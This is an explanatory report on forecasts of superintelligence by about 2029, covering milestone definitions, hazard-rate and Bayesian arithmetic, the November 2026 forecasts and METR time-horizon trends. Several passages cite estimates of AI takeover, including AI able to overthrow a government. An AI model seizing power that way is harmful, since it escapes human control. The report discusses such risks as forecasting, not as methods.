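# Probability estimates for superintelligence within a few years, and the evidence behind them

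## What a probability of near-term superintelligence means

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as proving theorems, running a company and choosing experiments. Some forecasters think someone will probably build it within one to three years, others put the chance at about 20%, and others at a few per cent. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but some of it arises only because forecasters estimate the probability of different events, consider different periods, or make different assumptions about what governments and companies will do.

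"Within a few years" means, roughly, by the end of 2029, which is a little over three years from the autumn of 2026.

### Superintelligence, AGI and the steps before them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. It roughly means AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive work, but people define it differently. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Both are useful concepts when seen from the valley, but hikers climbing the mountain can't tell exactly where the cloud begins. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar slightly higher, but accepts that the question is now debatable.

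Changing the wording of a forecasting question can move the answer by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although machines that met the first definition ought to be able to do any job. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones.

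The least demanding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). An AI company has one when it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test compares a company in which AI writes all the code with one in which people write all of it without any AI. The all-AI company must be at least as productive while spending no more than 5% of its computing power on running the coder. An AC could therefore be worse than a good engineer at some parts of the job and still pass, if it made up for this by working faster and running as many copies.

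A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must pass the AC test and also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a company with a SAR would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI help. The project's formal 2025 definition requires research taste equal to that of a human staff in which everyone is as good as the company's top researcher.

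Neither milestone requires any ability outside AI development, so a SAR might be a poor lawyer. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is the general milestone, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project makes this testable by asking whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs that exist in the United States today. It only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. The 95% threshold avoids a problem Ord raises with a common, stricter definition, the replacement of 99% of remote jobs. A forecast using that definition can depend on the last 1%, some of which people may reserve for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships.

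TED-AI is very nearly superintelligence in the ordinary sense. The project sets a higher bar for "artificial superintelligence", which must exceed the best humans by twice the margin by which the best humans exceed the median professional. The project's date for that milestone is therefore too late to use as its date for superintelligence in the ordinary sense. The SAR date is too early, but people often use it by mistake because a SAR could do the research that leads to the later milestones. In a November 2026 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" broadly enough to include both SAR and TED-AI. How long it would take to get from SAR to TED-AI is also disputed. In the project's simulations, the time from a SAR to the highest milestone ranges from a few months to much longer, because in some runs progress stalls until more computing power arrives.

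Some forecasters estimate when AI will have certain consequences instead of when it will have certain abilities. Ord's own forecast is for "transformative AI", loosely AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This suits his purpose of asking how soon people's plans need to produce results, but AI could become transformative well before or after it reaches any given level of ability on the ladder.

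On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a usage unrelated to the probability estimates in this report. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new name covers the same systems that the law already classed as AI. The White House has applied it to a web portal that answers questions about government services.

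### How developers make and test current systems

The leading systems are large language models, which developers train in two main stages. The first is pretraining. Engineers run a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, over an enormous body of text, most of it written by humans. The network repeatedly guesses the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the values to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of fragments, the network can produce fluent text and draw on a great deal of what people have written down. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests, and an algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to successful attempts. Because nobody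 has to show the model how to solve the problem, it can arrive at methods that no human demonstrated. The method still requires someone to supply the check, which is easy for a sorting program but hard for a research agenda whose worth may take years to become clear.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many forecasts of superintelligence start from a plot of successive models' scores on the same benchmark over time. The tasks have to be easy to score, so they tend to be short, self-contained problems with definite answers, unlike the long and ill-defined work that fills most professional jobs. Scores can also rise because a model was trained on similar questions. The AI Futures Project long relied on a set of software tasks from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and thought it the best benchmark available for this purpose. It still conceded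 that benchmarks are only a proxy for real-world abilities and that their trends sometimes break.

### Betting odds and the conditions attached to them

A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 20% chance by the end of 2029 is describing a degree of belief. Rain is different: a meteorologist can count how often it rained on past days like this one, and there are no past arrivals of superintelligence to count. The 20% means something like a fair price. The forecaster would think 20 cents about right for a ticket that pays a dollar if superintelligence arrives by the deadline and nothing if it does not. (Real bets on the question are awkward, since the winner might collect in a world where the money no longer matters much.)

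No calculation settles the probability of near-term superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence from being built, states in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that no sophisticated formal method can produce an arrival year. The AI Futures Project runs a formal model many times with varying inputs, but it bases only some of those inputs on data and the rest on intuition, and its members then adjust the output by judgement. The guesses in such a model are still guesses, but they are visible, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

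Many of the estimates also assume that there will be no substantial deliberate effort to slow AI down. Until August 2026, members of the AI Futures Project had not settled whether their forecasts allowed for governments intervening to slow AI, and some had explicitly assumed that no government would. That month, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they decided to forecast what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", but it still allows for delays caused by shortages of chips, electricity or investment.

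The condition can matter a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability if nobody deliberately slows development. She also thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will, in which case superintelligence would have only a 10% chance of arriving in time. Her unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. She could honestly report either 60% or 45%, but a newspaper that set one forecaster's conditional probability beside another's unconditional probability would be comparing two different things.

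### Turning a probability over several years into a yearly rate

Forecasts also cover periods of different lengths. To compare them it helps to convert each into a hazard rate: the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through *n* years without the event is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. A cumulative probability *P* over *n* years therefore gives

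*h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

For a 50% probability over two years, *h* is one minus the square root of 0.5, or about 29%. A 29% chance in the first year leaves a 71% chance that the event hasn't happened yet, and 29% of that 71% is about 21%, which brings the two-year total to 50%. Halving 50% gives 25%, which is too low because the second year's risk applies only to cases in which the event didn't happen in the first.

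| Stated forecast | Yearly hazard | Same hazard over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% within two years | 29% | 65% |
| 20% within two years | 11% | 28% |
| 60% within five years | 17% | 42% |

A 60% chance of superintelligence within five years is a much more cautious forecast than a 50% chance within two years. If the yearly chance is constant, 60% over five years implies only about 31% over the first two.

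The constant rate is a convenient assumption that few forecasters believe. If AI is speeding up AI research, the hazard should climb for a while. If superintelligence then fails to appear, that suggests present methods lack something, and the hazard should drop. Ord splits a TED-AI forecast from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project by US presidential term, with 28% in the present term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. If we assume for each term that TED-AI has not arrived before it, the chances for the three terms are 28%, 49% and 35%. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier.

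### Why a median date is a different answer

Forecasters often give a median date instead, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. The probability of superintelligence by the end of 2029 can't be worked out from a median alone. Suppose Anna thinks present methods have a 40% chance of reaching superintelligence by then, but that if they fail, the field will wait decades for a new idea. Her median might be 2050. Ben expects steady progress, slowed by the time it takes to build power stations and chip factories. His median is 2032, but he gives only a 5% chance by the end of 2029. Although Ben's median is 18 years earlier, Anna's forecast gives more reason to prepare for superintelligence by 2029, because she thinks it is eight times as likely by then.

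The mode, or single most likely year, can also be confused with the median. In the same Kokotajlo forecast, the mode was 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and the median was 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objected that several newspapers had compared its old mode with newer medians, which made its change of mind look larger than it was.

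Even specialists give inconsistent answers to the two kinds of question. The 2023 survey of AI academics asked some questions in the form "how probable is this by a given year?" and others in the form "by what year does this reach a given probability?". The answers would match if respondents' beliefs were consistent, but the AI Futures Project calls the gap between them huge and takes it as a sign that most respondents had not thought much about the subject. The gap is a reason to trust a survey median less than a forecast whose author has worked out how the probability changes from year to year.

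### Bayes' rule

Forecasters revise these probabilities as news comes in, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, meaning one chance for and four against.

Suppose that a man in a windowless office thinks there is a 20% chance that it is raining. A colleague comes in with an umbrella. He knows that she carries one on 80% of rainy days and on 20% of dry days, so the umbrella is four times as probable if it is raining as if it is not. That factor of four is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is

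new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying odds of 1 to 4 by four gives 4 to 4, or 50%. If a second colleague then arrives with an umbrella, he can multiply the odds again, but only to the extent that her choice was independent of the first colleague's. If both women heard the same radio forecast, the second umbrella adds little evidence to the first.

Now suppose instead that the first colleague carries an umbrella every day. He sees the same umbrella as before, but seeing it is now as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

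Evidence about near-term superintelligence includes events such as an AI solving a problem that had defeated mathematicians, or an AI company tripling its revenue. For each event, a forecaster has to estimate how probable it would be if superintelligence were close, and how probable it would be if superintelligence were still a long way off. People tend to skip the second estimate, and so overlook the possibility that the task was easier for a machine than anyone had supposed.

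## Current estimates, how they have moved and how earlier ones fared

Most current probabilities date from November 2026, when several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier within about three weeks. The main cause was a METR report published on 5 November. It concluded that AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gathers some of the most alarmed reactions, but adds that even most people who worry about AI taking over expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

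### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues said that all six of them thought a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He puts a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He would be surprised but not shocked if development continued without any slowdown and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027, which he considers only a possibility, but he also thinks giving it a negligible chance is a clear mistake.

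On 27 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes their main disagreement as the probability of an "intelligence explosion" before 2029. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research further. To count for these estimates, the loop must produce systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%.

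The two men's estimates in the conversation differ slightly from the summary. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance, over the next three years, of a loop that keeps going on a fixed stock of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could slip to 2028 or 2029, and that progress would then more likely than not accelerate a lot. For the combination to exceed 50% before 2029, he has to be fairly confident of both steps. If strong acceleration had a 70% chance, for instance, the probability of automation happening early enough would have to be above 71%. Patel also says in his introduction that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", which is much firmer than "slightly more likely than not".

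Paul Christiano helped introduce reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Coverage of the three lectures and long interview he gave in November contains several numbers for different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, absent any slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In the interview, Christiano himself was vaguer, saying there was "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies would produce systems much better than humans at almost everything.

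The 50% that people also attribute to Christiano is his rough probability of an AI takeover if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, according to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports two more statements about takeover, a "high risk" within three years and a "material risk" within six to 18 months. None of these statements forecasts when superintelligence will arrive, although a takeover that soon would require very capable AI first.

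Scott Alexander set out his estimates in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, before METR's November report. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also forecasts a "superhuman gap", the time from AGI until AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under a year, 50% under four years and 75% under ten.

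Academics give much later dates. In a 2023 survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Deadline | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
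| Lifland and colleagues | 10 Nov 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR | End of 2027 | No slowdown (implied) | Not far under 50% |
| Christiano, in Patel's summary | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | Within a year | No slowdown | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel's summary | 27 Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | None stated | Over 50% |
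| Erdil, in Patel's summary | 27 Nov 2026 | Intelligence explosion yielding AI better than any human expert | End of 2028 | None stated | About 20% |
| Alexander | Before Nov 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2027 | None stated | 25% |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 | None stated | 50% |

### Which estimates can be compared

Christiano's 1 in 3 and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for TED-AI are the easiest estimates to compare, since both assume that nobody slows development and their periods differ by less than two months. Christiano's event is more demanding because he has in mind systems much better than humans, while TED-AI only has to match the top experts. His view is therefore compatible with the lower half of the project's range. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project also forecast the same event over the same period,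 a SAR in 2027. They disagree by less than the tone of their posts suggests, because "likely" can mean 55% and "not so far under" 50% can mean 40%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil answered the same question, so their numbers are directly comparable, and Patel reports that both think the gap between them is not huge. Kokotajlo's estimate of over 50% by the end of 2028 implies a yearly hazard of at least 28%, and Erdil's 20% implies about 10%. Erdil's spoken estimate of 10–20% over three years is lower, at 3.5% to 7% a year. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040, which on its own would not show that he gives an intelligence explosion roughly a 20% chance before 2029.

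Alexander's 25% is for AGI by 2027, a much lower bar than superintelligence, so comparing it with the other forecasts takes some arithmetic. Suppose that "by 2027" means by the end of that year, and that the time from AGI to superhuman AI doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. AGI that arrived at the end of 2027 would have two years to become superhuman by the end of 2029. Alexander's figures imply roughly a 33% chance of a gap that short, and 25% × 33% is about 8%. The chance that AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029 and becomes superhuman by the end of 2029 adds one or two points, for a total of about 10%. His actual probability is probably somewhat higher, because AI that improves itself would both bring AGI forward and shorten the gap.

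The AI Impacts figure is only a median, so it can't be converted in the same way. Its respondents also answered three years before the other forecasters, so much of the difference may come from what has happened since.

The forecasts are also not fully independent, so each additional one adds less evidence than it would on its own. Most of the November changes were responses to one report. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project's timelines. He says he sides with Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones partly because he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that shortages of computing power won't slow the discovery of better methods. Kokotajlo adjusted one of his August inputs out of partial deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

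### Claims of 80% or more within five years

Forecasters have given probabilities that high for lesser milestones. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would exist by April 2030 if progress were as fast as technically feasible.

Patel makes the boldest claim about something close to superintelligence. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes him as predicting that "by 2030" AIs will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is practically the definition of TED-AI. He states this without hedging but gives no probability, so he could mean 95% or 60%. Christiano's second lecture describes a similar scenario, in which billions of AI systems outperform the best humans at everything four years from now, but he says only that this *could* happen if recent years are a guide.

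The AI Futures Project's range can yield an 80% figure if the yearly hazard is held constant, but that is a poor assumption. Under it, a 35% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 becomes about 69% by the end of 2029, and a 65% chance becomes about 94%. The project expects TED-AI soon because it expects a feedback loop to take hold in 2027. If 2027 and most of 2028 passed without one, its members would have good reason to lower the hazard for 2029.

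### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

Kokotajlo's recorded forecasts go back to 2018, when he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040 on the forecasting website Metaculus. The AI Futures Project reads that as a median of roughly 2070. In November 2020 he put the chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50%, and when he joined OpenAI in late 2022 his median for AGI dropped to 2027. Lifland's median in 2021 was about 2060, because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 the next year, after AI did far better on two benchmarks than he and other forecasters had expected, and by April 2025 it was 2031.

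In April 2025 the project also published *AI 2027*, its month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion in 2027. Alexander, who helped write it, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the single most likely year, but that his median had moved to 2028 while the team was working. Kokotajlo attributed the change mainly to an argument by Lifland and the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, who estimated when AI would reach the maximum score on a benchmark and then added time for the differences between the benchmark and real work. He suspected that he found the argument persuasive because the gains from pretraining had seemed to be slowing.

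Both men moved their estimates later during the rest of 2025. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August and to 2030 in November, when he said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his estimate to 2033 in July, after the team corrected its model and after evidence of "downlift", where AI tools slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November, based on intermediate results from a new model that the project published in December as the AI Futures Model. In January 2026 their medians for AGI, by which they meant TED-AI, were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland.

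The April 2026 revision went the other way, toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used a newer version of METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. After adding recently tested models, they concluded that the horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgement about what the job requires of an AI rather than the result of a measurement. The update also mentions rapidly rising sales of coding tools, and researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation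 when they could have backed down.

By August the dates had moved only a little further. The authors had added two new ways of estimating when coding would be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. To their surprise, these roughly agreed with the older method, and they said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later they revised their dates again, mostly because of METR's report. Even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive of their August forecasts, had implied a less than 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as they now inferred from METR's figures.

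| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

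The rows use different milestones, which makes the last move look smaller than it was. A SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder. After METR's report, Lifland brought his median for a SAR forward by roughly three years, from about 2030.

The medians also don't show how much of the disagreement was about the later years. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Brendan Halstead, all working from the same model and evidence, each gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by some point in the first half of 2027. But Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by 2030, Halstead by 2050 and Lifland by 2070.

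### Model outputs and personal medians

All the dates in the table are personal forecasts, which can differ considerably from the output of the project's model. In April 2025, two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, the coding milestone the project used at the time. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or omit something important. In January 2026, he placed the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the newer model did, but TED-AI a year and a half earlier. He put TED-AI earlier because he thought the model made the final stage before it too slow by leaving out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy.

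The gap is smaller in Kokotajlo's August forecast. His personal median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, while a simple extrapolation of coding speed-up from his median inputs gives May 2028. The project's November calculations gave dates for a SAR ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

Newspapers have repeatedly confused Lifland's forecasts with Kokotajlo's. When the project launched its model's website, the page showed the results for Lifland's inputs by default. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that these dates were Kokotajlo's. The project has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

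### How earlier forecasts fared

The fullest recent review of AI forecasts is by the writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. He puts each predicted value next to the actual one and, for his own formal forecasts, also counts how many results fell within the interval he had given.

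Many of his comparisons come from LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
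| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
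| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Todd's own benchmark forecasts were well above the panel's average but still far too low. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. By that rule, superintelligence promised in two years would take two to six, although nobody has checked whether the rule holds over periods that long.

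The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a million-dollar Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. Mathematicians haven't formally validated it yet, and doing so could take several years. But by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems that Todd calls important. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

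Some forecasts were too low, but Todd and most of the other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's estimate of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

He attributes his errors to two causes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or slow down again, so he often predicted a pace in between, but it stayed fast. He also thought of a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as a gain of two percentage points, when it was a doubling that put the score on course to reach 8% and then 16%.

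The AI Futures Project reviewed the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* and estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 it revised this to 70–90%. An event that the scenario places two years after publication would take a little over three years at 65% and about 27 months at 90%. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts available. It described what its authors considered the most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecasts, so they already expected events to move more slowly than the scenario.

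### Why this record says little about superintelligence

The forecasters in Todd's comparison can't yet be ranked by their accuracy on superintelligence, because none of their deadlines for it has passed. Neither the superforecasters who underestimated FrontierMath nor Kokotajlo expected superintelligence by the autumn of 2026, and all of them were correct.

Some sceptics thought superintelligence was far off because they expected benchmark scores and sales to rise slowly, and events have now removed that reason. The record so far does not count against sceptics who expected high scores but doubted that these would add up to general ability. Erdil has changed his view since an earlier interview with Patel, which opens with a chapter headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". But he still doubts whether AI can keep improving AI research on a fixed stock of computers, which no FrontierMath score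 can settle.

The misses are also related, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all depend on the same few companies' models, and most of the mistakes Todd describes in his own forecasts come from one wrong guess about whether the faster pace would last. A forecaster who got that one question right in early 2025 would have done well on nearly every row of the scorecard.

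Most of the questions were about results that a computer can score. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts look much worse when compared with work inside AI companies. He reports that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart imply. His evidence covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, so both results could be true. Revenue also exceeded the superforecasters' estimate, which is harder for Naam to explain because customers don't pay for benchmark scores. However, high revenue doesn't show that AI is close to replacing the people who use it, since a tool can be very valuable without doing so.

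Forecasts of how much AI speeds up AI research would be a more relevant test. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate is that the overall pace at Anthropic is about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, but this includes some acceleration from causes other than AI. Anthropic also withheld the most important evidence from the published version. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

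The end of 2027 will bring the first real test of the November forecasts, and it may be less decisive than many people expect. Suppose one forecaster gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving by then and another gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of just under two, because they gave that result a 95% chance and the first gave it 50%. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the first by a factor of ten. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz makes the same point with the 2016 US election, in which the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a real chance while others gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance. Had Clinton won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

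## How extrapolated trends yield a date

Most calculated forecasts of superintelligence use the same method. The forecaster chooses a measure of AI ability, usually METR's time horizon, and fits a trend to the results of past models. She then decides what level of the measure would amount to some milestone, such as the Automated Coder, and extends the trend to find the date it reaches that level. Finally, she adds the time she expects it to take to get from the milestone to superintelligence.

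### How METR measures a time horizon

Ordinary benchmarks are poorly suited to long trend lines because models soon reach the top score, and scores on the harder replacement can't be compared with scores on the old test. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem in 2025 by rating every task by how long it takes a person, which puts a two-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale.

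The version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and 31 of them take people eight hours or longer. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, the organisation hires skilled professionals, asks them to work as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI model with access to software tools then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

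P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and *b* is 1, it succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is half an hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can keep working. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve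 them in parallel. METR's idea of a long task is work such as debugging a complex system, in which each repair exposes a new fault.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the 50% horizons of several leading models. The GPT-2 figure comes from Second Thoughts.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
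| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR originally found a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. In January 2026 it found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Some of the speed-up came from remeasuring old models on a new set of tasks. With the previous set, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper.

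The newest points are also the least certain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limit was. If we measure only from o1 to Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 3.4 months with the central estimate, 4.8 months with the low end of the interval and 2.1 months with the high end. Lee concludes that nobody can yet tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

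### From a horizon to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon on METR's chart was 3 hours 6 minutes. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year (about 2,000 hours), the level Kokotajlo chose in April, the horizon must grow 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. Kokotajlo's earlier choice of three years, or 6,000 hours, would take another 1.6 doublings.

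| Doubling time | One-year horizon | Three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 27 months (August 2028) | 32 months (January 2029) |
| 4 months | 37 months (June 2029) | 44 months (about the end of 2029) |
| 7 months | 65 months (October 2031) | 76 months (September 2032) |

These dates are for an Automated Coder, which is well short of superintelligence. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was about a year after his median for an Automated Coder, and Lifland's was about three years after. Adding those gaps to June 2029 gives mid-2030 or mid-2032. This trend alone gives superintelligence before 2030 only with the 89-day doubling time and a gap of not much more than a year. People who give high probabilities for 2027 or 2028 rely on other assumptions, mainly that AI will speed up AI research.

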